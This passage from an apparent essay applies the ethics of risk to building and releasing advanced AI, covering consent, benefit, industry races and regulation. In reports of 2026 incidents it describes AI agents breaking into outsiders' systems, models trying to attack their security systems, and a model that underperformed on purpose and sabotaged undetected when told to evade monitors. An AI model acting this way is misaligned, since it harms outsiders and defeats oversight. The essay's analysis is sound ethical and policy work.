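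In 2025, Kolker's group extended the method from single choices to plans in its work on machine ethics planning. It uses a version of the *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which each action can lead to several situations, each with a given probability, and the machine must then act again. A computer can use such a model to work out long sequences of events that nobody has listed individually, but someone still has to decide which events the model contains and which moral theories the machine applies to them.

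## Whether AI developers may expose the public to risk

Kolker's program is meant to help a machine choose between actions, but the earlier decision to build the machine can itself expose other people to risk. Most writing on the ethics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is about how to align its goals with human values. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) objects that this skips the prior question of whether anyone should build AGI.

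Few philosophical papers on AI seem to use Hansson's ethics of risk, and those that do use only part of it. Kolker and colleagues apply hypothetical retrospection to a machine's own choices. Douglas and colleagues use the three risk roles, but their examples are surgical tools and self-driving taxis. The mathematician Olle Häggström cites Hansson on informed consent in an essay about the leading AI companies. None of them applies the reciprocal benefit test to those companies.

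### Who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, decide whether to build and release the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their investors hope for profits, and millions of customers get a useful product. But the risks extend to people who never use these systems. A woman without a computer can lose her savings if criminals use AI to break into her bank.

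Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who is vulnerable to 24 kinds of AI risk and who is responsible for dealing with them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts used a scale from 1 to 5, and these were the typical median ratings:

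| Group | Role in the risk | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Developers of general-purpose AI | Decide, benefit and bear some risk | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Users | Benefit and bear risk | 4–5 | 3 at most |
| Other affected people | Bear risk, and may benefit | 4–5 | 2–3 |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. Companies that supply computing power scored only 2 for vulnerability to most risks.

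The study defines responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence. A high score could therefore mean that developers ought to act, that they have the skills to act, or that they contribute to the danger. These three meanings should be kept apart in a moral judgement. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same gap between vulnerability and responsibility exists in aviation and medicine, where passengers and patients depend on engineers and manufacturers. In those industries, binding standards and liability put pressure on the people who make the decisions. They think comparable mechanisms for AI are new or missing.

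The experts put the chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and at 12% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These figures are averages of personal estimates. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of the chance of human extinction. The two thresholds are also very different, since a million deaths valued at €5 million each would come to €5 trillion.

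### Outsiders whose systems AI agents entered

Some risks to outsiders have already materialised. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, reached other people's systems without permission. OpenAI reported that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. AI agents also reached the Australian Medicare portal without permission.

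The outsiders had not agreed to take part in anyone's experiment. A company also can't justify exposing them to risk by saying that it tests its systems before release, because a test can itself impose the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes the related point that a company can only test a model by running it, so the people around the test must rely on safeguards before anyone knows how dangerous the model is.

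These break-ins are good evidence that developers don't always keep their systems within the limits they set. They provide much less evidence about the chance that AI will kill large numbers of people. But even someone who doubts that this will ever happen has to explain what entitled the companies to endanger the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

Douglas and colleagues argue that developers choose how to limit the danger from their systems and whether to follow the relevant rules. Developers might plead that nobody can predict exactly what a system built by machine learning will do, and Douglas and colleagues accept that this reduces developers' control but not that it removes these choices. One could add that developers also choose whether to run a system they can't predict.

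### Whether the public gains enough

The most natural defence is that the public gets something in return. Suppose AI is worth €500 a year to a user. If we value a death at €5 million, as in the plant case, she gains overall only if AI adds less than 1 in 10,000 to her yearly risk of death. For a non-user who gains €20 a year from cheaper goods, the added risk must be below 1 in 250,000.

Some developers' own estimates are much higher. Häggström reports that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25%. A 10% chance of being killed is an expected harm of €500,000, which equals a thousand years of the user's benefit. If the risk is anywhere near that high, the benefit of better software can't justify it.

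A far larger benefit might justify exposing the public to risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure most diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, not to somebody playing Russian roulette, because refusing the operation is also dangerous.

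His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, their yearly risk of death would stay as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that launching it kills everyone at once, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{so } x < 97\%.$$

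If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33%. Bostrom's later models allow for people's caution, a preference for earlier benefits, and progress in AI safety. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best strategy is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers would learn most about its dangers once they had the actual system to study.

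Launching superintelligence is a much better candidate for a fair exchange than the plant, because the people who would bear the risk are also the ones who might live longer. But people have very different amounts to lose. Consider a woman of 80 with 5 years left and a child with 70 years left. If a launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives each of them 20 extra years, the woman's expected remaining life rises to 12.5 years and the child's falls to 45. The launch fails the reciprocal benefit test because it shortens the child's expected life. It also fails under ex ante contractualism, because the child's complaint about losing 25 expected years is stronger than the woman's complaint about forgoing 7.5 if nobody launches.

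If success would instead give each of them 1,400 years, both gain so much that the launch passes both comparisons, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone. So the verdict depends on a medical prediction that nobody can yet test. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ, and thinks giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor would favour an earlier launch. A parent could reasonably object that a child's life shouldn't depend on how optimistic somebody is about curing old age.

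The 97% figure also comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. As with the plant's filter, it is fairer to compare an immediate launch with a safer way of getting most of the same benefit. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk. In Bostrom's model, where 1 in 40 people dies each year, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to below about 18%.

Even this exaggerates the harm of a short delay. One death in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, but 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 62 million a year. At the actual rate, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the risk from 20% to about 19.4%. The difference matters less for long delays, because more of the people alive today would reach old age. Still, 62 million deaths a year is an enormous loss, and anyone who wants to wait should be able to say what the delay will achieve.

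Bostrom's comparison with surgery is also weak because the heart patient decides for himself. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He doubts that most people would accept a serious risk of extinction in return for a very long life, and regards imposing that exchange on them as paternalism. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of the paper's calculation concedes that it leaves out preferences ordinary people usually have, such as wanting their children to be happy or the world not to end. Those preferences have to count under Hansson's criterion, since it concerns each person's own advantage.

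Bostrom could answer that refusing to launch superintelligence also decides for people, including patients who would gladly take the risk. It does, but a developer whose superintelligence kills everyone has killed people who wanted no part in it, whereas patients who die without it die of a disease that no developer gave them. The right against risk covers only the first case, although a duty to help the sick might still be a strong reason to build.

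Equity is a separate difficulty. The experts in the Delphi study ranked the concentration of power and the unfair distribution of benefits among the five most severe AI risks. They gave it an 18% chance of reaching catastrophic severity by 2030, and 11% even with pragmatic precautions. A developer who appeals to shared benefits to justify risk should therefore be able to explain how those benefits will reach people who own no part of the company. And since the experts think cost-effective precautions would remove nearly half of the danger from dangerous capabilities, the benefits of AI can't justify exposing people to that part of the danger.

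### Whether it helps that developers share the danger

If AI kills everyone, it will kill its developers and their children too. The developers therefore have a strong reason to be careful, unlike the plant's managers, who live at a safe distance.

Häggström's essay begins with a case that shows the limits of this defence. A taxi driver offers to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. He would die along with his passengers, but he still may not jump the bridge unless they agree. Häggström notes that the driver at least asks, and thinks that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has asked few people, if any, for permission to risk their lives.

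Sharing a danger is different from exchanging risks. Drivers are allowed to endanger one another partly because each gets permission to drive in return. The public gets no comparable permission from AI developers, and the developers stand to gain much more than the public does. Bostrom mentions that people who join a successful launch might receive disproportionate profits and glory. A founder who could become one of the most powerful people in history might accept a risk that would be foolish for almost anyone else.

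He may also be less cautious than other people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term *Faust parameter* for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and gives his own as 2%. Häggström points out that if a company accepted a 2% risk for one model, it would presumably accept it for the next, and so would its rivals. If the risks were independent, the chance of human extinction would exceed 50% after 35 such releases. A simpler problem with using anyone's personal figure is that a person who would accept a 2% risk for himself has no authority to accept it for his neighbours.

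Developers mostly don't share the risk of harms short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues attribute developers' middling vulnerability scores to their exposure to liability, reputational damage and regulation, rather than to the direct harms that users and the public suffer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes a company's February 2025 annual report, which warns that problems with AI "may result in reputational harm and increased liability exposure." This is weak evidence of the company's attitude, since such reports exist to tell investors about risks to the company, and the same passage mentions effects on society. But it illustrates how a developer's risk of losing money in a lawsuit differs from the public's risk of injury.

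Douglas and colleagues' worry about domination leads to a similar verdict for a different reason. Passengers depend on the driver's decision whether or not he shares the risk, so they would need some way to stop him to be protected.

### Whether it matters that someone else would build it

Häggström thinks the leaders of AI companies know about the danger, since several of them have talked about it publicly. One explanation he gives for their continuing is that they expect somebody else to build the technology if they don't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) attributes this belief to Elon Musk, the head of xAI. It describes the race as a collective action problem, in which a company that stops alone loses its position without removing the danger.

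A careful company can have a serious moral argument for building advanced AI alongside reckless ones. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12% if only reckless companies build it, and 10% if a careful company joins them and other companies copy its safety methods. Joining then reduces the danger to everybody, which looks like an excellent reason on Steigleder's view that imposing a risk requires sufficient reasons.

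The argument depends on the direction of that change. If the newcomer makes its rivals hurry, the chance of catastrophe might rise from 12% to 13% instead. The industry's history is not encouraging. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later led others to found Anthropic and xAI. Each group could have sincerely believed that it would make the race safer, but more companies are now racing. The experts in the Delphi study rated competition between developers as one of the most severe risks, with a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

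The reciprocal benefit test applies to the system as a whole, so it doesn't excuse a company merely because its own contribution makes little difference. If each of thirteen plants were excused because its neighbours would breathe the fumes of the other twelve anyway, none would ever have to install a filter. Häggström similarly replies that this reasoning explains a company's conduct without excusing it. He compares companies that reason this way to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

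Organisations also sometimes abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed research, press reports and real cases to find out why. They found ethical concerns, but also objections from staff or customers, technical problems, changed priorities, lack of money and legal worries. This shows that outside pressure can stop individual projects. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a hospital that gives up a disappointing diagnostic tool doesn't have to worry that a competitor will gain world leadership as a result.

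One way to test a developer's sincerity is to ask what it would do if its rivals agreed to stop. A company that builds AI only because others would anyway should want an agreement that binds all of them, and should accept inspections to prove it is complying. If it opposes every such agreement, it probably has a different reason for building.

A company could still have honest doubts about a particular agreement to pause. Bostrom lists many ways a pause might backfire. Work could continue in secret or move to less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could shift it to the military. Computers would go on improving during the pause, so progress afterwards might be dangerously sudden. Enforcing the pause might also require an oppressive system of control. These are good reasons to design an agreement carefully, and some may be reasons to reject a bad one, but they don't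 show that a company may do whatever its least careful rival would do.

### Whether users have accepted the risk

Using a chatbot is voluntary, and users agree to terms of service. Hansson also suggests that people accept a practice by making use of its advantages. A company can argue with some justification that a customer who relies on a chatbot's legal advice, after a clear warning that it makes mistakes, has accepted the risk of bad advice.

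But a customer's consent covers only the risks of using the product. A customer who wants help with a letter hasn't agreed to let the company run a system capable of attacking hospitals. Nor has she turned down precautions the company could have taken, any more than the worker with the unguarded saw turned down a guard. Cancelling her account would barely change her risk from an AI catastrophe, so the company isn't relying on her consent to that risk.

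People who never signed up have accepted even less of the risk than users have, and users can't consent for them, just as passengers in a self-driving taxi can't consent for pedestrians.

The company could offer non-users money, as McCarthy's payment test suggests. If a new system carried a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, each person would bear €5 of expected harm, and paying all 8 billion people would cost €40 billion. A very rich company might just be able to afford that. At a risk of 1 in 100, it would owe each person €50,000, a total of €400 trillion. It also couldn't promise to compensate people afterwards, because nobody would be left to receive the money.

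Häggström doubts that the medical idea of informed consent can be extended to everyone whom AI development puts at risk. Giving everyone a veto would bring back the stalemate, but without a veto the word "consent" is misleading, because the arrangement, in Hansson's phrase, "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic institutions, and in his reply to Bostrom he calls consent from a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum.

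### Whether governments and the public have agreed

Developers can answer that elected governments already license power stations and set speed limits without asking each resident, and could restrict AI too. This arrangement fits Hansson's condition on influence quite well, since an equal vote gives each person as much influence as everyone in the same position could have. If voters can remove a government that takes too many risks, it seems wrong for a philosopher to overrule the voters.

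But a government hasn't approved a risk it has never considered. Häggström argues that real democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025, he saw no such elections. Most of the leading companies are also American, and Americans are only about 4% of the people who would die in a global catastrophe. They can elect a government that accepts the danger for the United States, but people in other countries have no vote in that election.

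Laws can also let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, examined the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, under which most providers of high-risk systems would assess their own compliance. They warned that spreading decisions about acceptable risk to fundamental rights among companies and standards bodies could leave those decisions without democratic legitimacy. Their criticism concerns the draft rather than the adopted Act, but the same problem arises under any law that requires risk to be "acceptable" and lets the developer decide what that means.

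Chung and Schiff, in *AI and the Social Contract*, compare AI governance with five theories of political legitimacy and distinguish explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. None of the three does much to justify the risk developers impose. Hardly anyone has explicitly voted for it. Silence might count as tacit consent if people could avoid the danger by objecting or leaving, but nobody can move out of reach of a global catastrophe. Hypothetical consent depends on what people would accept on fair terms, which brings back the questions about who gains and who loses. A majority can impose an unfair risk on a minority, so a licence from an elected government can't by itself turn a one-sided risk into a fair exchange.

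Public opinion is therefore relevant, though not decisive. Häggström cites press reports of polls from 2023 and 2025 as signs that, at least in the West, a silent majority wants to slow the race to superintelligence. Such polls are reasonable evidence against a developer who claims that people have already agreed. They are less useful for deciding what people would agree to, because the answer can change with the question. Someone might say yes to "Should companies develop AI more slowly?" and no to "Should companies develop AI more slowly if this delays a cure for cancer by five years?" She might change her answer again if a third question mentioned the chance of extinction.

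The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Like Hansson's right against risk, this puts the burden on those who want to impose the danger. The phrase "strong public buy-in" leaves open how large the majority must be and whether it must be a majority of the whole world. On a loose reading, a bare majority in the country where the companies are based would be enough, even though nearly everyone who bears the risk would have no say.

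## Applying hypothetical retrospection to the training and release of AI systems

Until voters or lawmakers decide how much risk AI developers may impose, each company has to judge whether a model is ready to release. Its managers can at least consider whether they could defend the release in each future that might follow.

### A constructed release decision

Suppose a company has built an AI model that can find unknown flaws in other people's software. The company can sell the complete model now, sell it now but let only a small group of vetted testers use the hacking features, or wait six months while it improves the safeguards. The model is worth €10 a month to each of 10 million customers, so if the company waits, they will lose benefits worth €600 million. The company estimates a 5% chance that criminals will use the complete model to shut down a hospital within a year, and thinks that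 restricting the hacking features would cut this to 1%.

The viewpoints are set one year after the decision, when the effects of a six-month delay would be visible. The scores are stipulated and use the same scale as those for the plant.

| Viewpoint | Release as planned | Release with restricted features | Delay by six months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital | 8 | 3 | 1 |
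| The model breaks into an outsider's computers by itself | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| No harm occurs | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A less careful rival releases similar features first | Cannot happen | 2 | 4 |
| Worst degree | 8 | 4 | 5 |

Luck shouldn't change how wrong a decision was, so each score measures only how hard it would be to answer the strongest complaint someone in that branch could make, given what the company knew when it decided.

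If the company sells the complete model and criminals attack a hospital, the patients can ask why it sold hacking features to everyone. If it had restricted those features, it could answer that it had removed four-fifths of the risk. If it delays the release and no harm occurs, its customers can complain that the delay cost them €600 million. If a careless rival releases first, hospitals can complain that the careful company withheld tools their security staff could have used to protect them.

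Hansson's rule selects the restricted release because its worst score is the lowest, but only by one point. Suppose an engineer points out that the restriction works mainly by blocking dangerous requests, which does little to stop a model that breaks into computers without being asked. If the managers agree and raise the restricted release's score for such an accident from 4 to 6, delay becomes the best option. Suppose instead that they keep that score at 4 but find they need only two months to improve the safeguards. The customers' complaint about the delay might then fall from 5 to 3, which would tie delay with the restricted release at 4.

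Releasing the complete model is not the best option in any of these versions. To make it the best, the managers would have to lower its scores for both misuse and accidents, which they could hardly justify when a restriction with few drawbacks would remove most of the danger.

Delaying the release doesn't remove the risk of an accident, because the company can keep training and testing the model in the meantime. It therefore needs to apply the method to those activities separately from the release. The alternatives might be to continue as before, to continue without internet access or to stop.

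### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI chose something like the restricted release for GPT-6 Astra. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company found in August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its own safety framework. It then delayed parts of the work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public example of a leading AI company slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

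OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the company's later reasons for going ahead. By September, OpenAI believed Astra had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company planned a broad release but at first reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested whether the model could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Other safeguards may catch some of the remaining 8.5%.

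The restrictions also burdened honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. These users have a valid complaint, but OpenAI could answer it much more easily than one from a hospital that criminals had attacked using Astra.

OpenAI would find it harder to justify its decisions to the victim of an accident. It tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems when given very difficult tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But two days after publishing those results, the company admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's misbehaviour was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without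 being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI also found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. All these results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the predecessor is a low standard. If Astra broke into a firm's computers, the firm could fairly say that OpenAI had known its monitors might miss this. That is a reason to raise the restricted release's accident score, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI should have waited.

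OpenAI did hold back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than before and a tendency to exceed authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A common objection to waiting is that competitors will release their models anyway, and Anthropic launched a competing model the same day.

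Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. Customers could use the original Astra in the meantime, so their complaint about the delay would have been fairly weak. The case suggests that managers may exaggerate how much a delay harms customers when they imagine them going without AI altogether.

Bloomberg reports that OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. This restriction resembles the plant's filter because the company can continue most of its work while outsiders face much less risk. The models may learn less about using websites, but OpenAI could defend that loss far more easily than another break-in.

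Anthropic moved in the other direction in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It could reasonably argue that pausing alone might only give the lead to a less careful developer. But if its model then harmed an outsider, the company would have to explain that it would have stopped if its rivals had been further behind, which means her protection would have depended on a race she had no part in.

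### A company looks back

OpenAI had to judge one of its decisions in real retrospect when it appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that one of the company's unreleased models accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. The company said the model had not accessed any personal health records.

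Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when a questioner asked why OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers immediately, he answered, "In retrospect, we should have done what you're suggesting."

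In Hansson's terms, this is regret about the decision, not only about its outcome. OpenAI knew in August that its model had reached non-public data, and that was enough to see that the government would want to know. If its staff had imagined explaining the delay to Parliament, they would probably have sent a better message sooner. Kwon said in OpenAI's defense that the situation was new, which may excuse some confusion about whom to contact but hardly excuses weeks of silence.

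OpenAI seems to have changed its conduct. KBC reports that it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, and Information Age reports that it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. OpenAI also says it is spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing its records. These are good examples of fulfilling the duties to communicate and to search for knowledge. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. That may be wise, but a company that endangers other people's websites shouldn't leave the owners to pay for the protection.

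### When nobody is left to judge

No one would be left to hold an inquiry after human extinction. For such a future, Hansson suggests imagining an evaluator who shares the decision-maker's moral standards. The lack of a real judge is not a logical problem, because the method relies on present values and information.

Human extinction creates a practical problem for hypothetical retrospection, because Hansson relies on realistic situations to make people take a decision seriously, and he admits that the imagined evaluator is an exception to that realism. A plant manager can imagine talking to the family of a neighbour who died, but a developer who imagines extinction has no survivors to imagine talking to.

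The imagined evaluator is also too much like the developer. A founder who would accept a 10% risk of extinction for a chance to cure ageing will imagine an evaluator who would accept it too. A callous plant manager can deceive himself in the same way, but he can expect that after an accident he may have to answer to people with different values.

It would be better to set the viewpoint shortly before extinction, which Hansson's method permits. Imagine a nurse who has never used AI and learns that she and her children will die within a week. The developer can tell her that the risk was only 1% and that success might have cured her patients. She can reply that nobody asked her, and that the company could have halved the risk by waiting a year. If extinction would come without warning, the developer should still answer the objections she would have made.

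The score for the extinction branch should depend on how likely extinction was and what the company did to prevent it. If extinction always got the highest possible score, delay would score as badly as immediate release, since a rival might still cause extinction during the delay. Nobody can learn from extinction afterwards, as OpenAI could by improving its procedures after the Medicare breach, so people with different values need to examine the developer's defence beforehand.

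### Poor estimates as an excuse

Hansson's claim that uncertainty tends to make more choices permissible appears to help developers whose estimates are poor. Suppose the company in the constructed case estimates a 1% risk of misuse from a few days of testing, and the true figure could be between 0.1% and 10%. The company might argue that because the risk is unknown, nobody can tell it not to release the model.

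In Hansson's more precise version of the principle, uncertainty about a probability estimate weakens any moral argument based on it, so we have to look at who is relying on the estimate. In Hansson's example, a physician is freer to choose between two drugs when the estimates are poor, because poor estimates weaken the argument for a duty to prescribe one of them.

The AI company is in the opposite position. Outsiders have a right not to be exposed to risk, and the company uses its 1% estimate to argue that it may override this right. If the estimate is unreliable, that argument is weaker but the right remains, so uncertainty narrows the company's choices. The physician is also choosing between two treatments for the benefit of the same patient, whereas the company would be imposing risk on people who may gain very little.

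The outsiders don't need a precise probability if they have a serious reason for concern, such as Astra's ability to turn unknown flaws into working attacks in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's decision in August to delay work because it couldn't rule out a critical capability was the right response to this kind of uncertainty. If a critic had no evidence, a developer could fairly object that accepting the complaint would make any new product impermissible, because somebody can always invent a danger.

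A company still has some leeway when it is unsure how best to protect people. If two monitoring systems cost the same and the company can't tell which catches more break-ins, it may use the one its engineers know better. But it should keep testing both.

### Outside checks and their legal status

The company has so far been scoring its own decisions. Companies in safety-critical industries have long had to defend theirs in a written *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for an AI model would let outsiders find a missing branch or a suspiciously low score before release. It should also explain why the company rejected safer alternatives, since a model can look acceptably safe until someone points out a simple restriction that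 would make it safer.

**Evaluators and audits.** Independent auditors could check the safety case and the company's promises to inform and improve. According to Tam's *United States*, the federal approach in late November was largely voluntary, and bills to require audits and pre-release evaluations had not yet become law. However, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and even an honest one gives outsiders little influence if the company can ignore the findings.

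**Incident reports.** California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document matching its practices to California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Australia is considering whether to require reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told an inquiry there that it would welcome the requirement.

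**Liability and insurance.** Liability would make the duty to compensate legally enforceable, but only if victims know what happened to them. Orwat and colleagues make this point about European data-protection and anti-discrimination law, which leaves people to discover violations and then seek redress. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, so liability needs compulsory reporting to work. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies in September. Compulsory insurance would make careless developers pay more in advance if insurers could tell which ones were careless, though no insurer could cover a global catastrophe. Tam's list of duties for developers covers audits, reports and similar safeguards, but not insurance.

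Courts can sometimes act before legislators pass a new law. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

**The power to block a release** would give outsiders the most influence, because a company couldn't hear their objections and release the model anyway. By early December, Congress had three serious proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before the release of any advanced model, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. None is law, and SAFE AI is only a discussion draft.

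A power to intervene also has to cover training. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, still in committee in late November, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. It might well not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before representatives introduced the bill, because that attack began during a test of an unreleased model.

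The public could also have influence through representatives on company boards. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system would reserve board seats for a public-interest advocate, a union representative and a safety specialist. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the proposal as a framework not yet introduced as a bill. These members could be outvoted by the other directors, but they would at least hear about a dangerous release beforehand.

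Voters may have more influence than they had when Häggström looked for elections in which AI was a central issue. In the American elections of November 2026, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many may have been thinking of their electricity bills, so the poll doesn't show that they considered the risk of a catastrophe. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but the form of their AI policy is still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and a Republican president can veto their bills.

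Foreigners have no vote in these decisions. Australia can require OpenAI to report the next break-in and fine it for failing to, but only the United States can readily stop the test that causes the break-in. To give Australians comparable influence, the two governments would have to agree on common rules for such tests and let inspectors from both countries check them.
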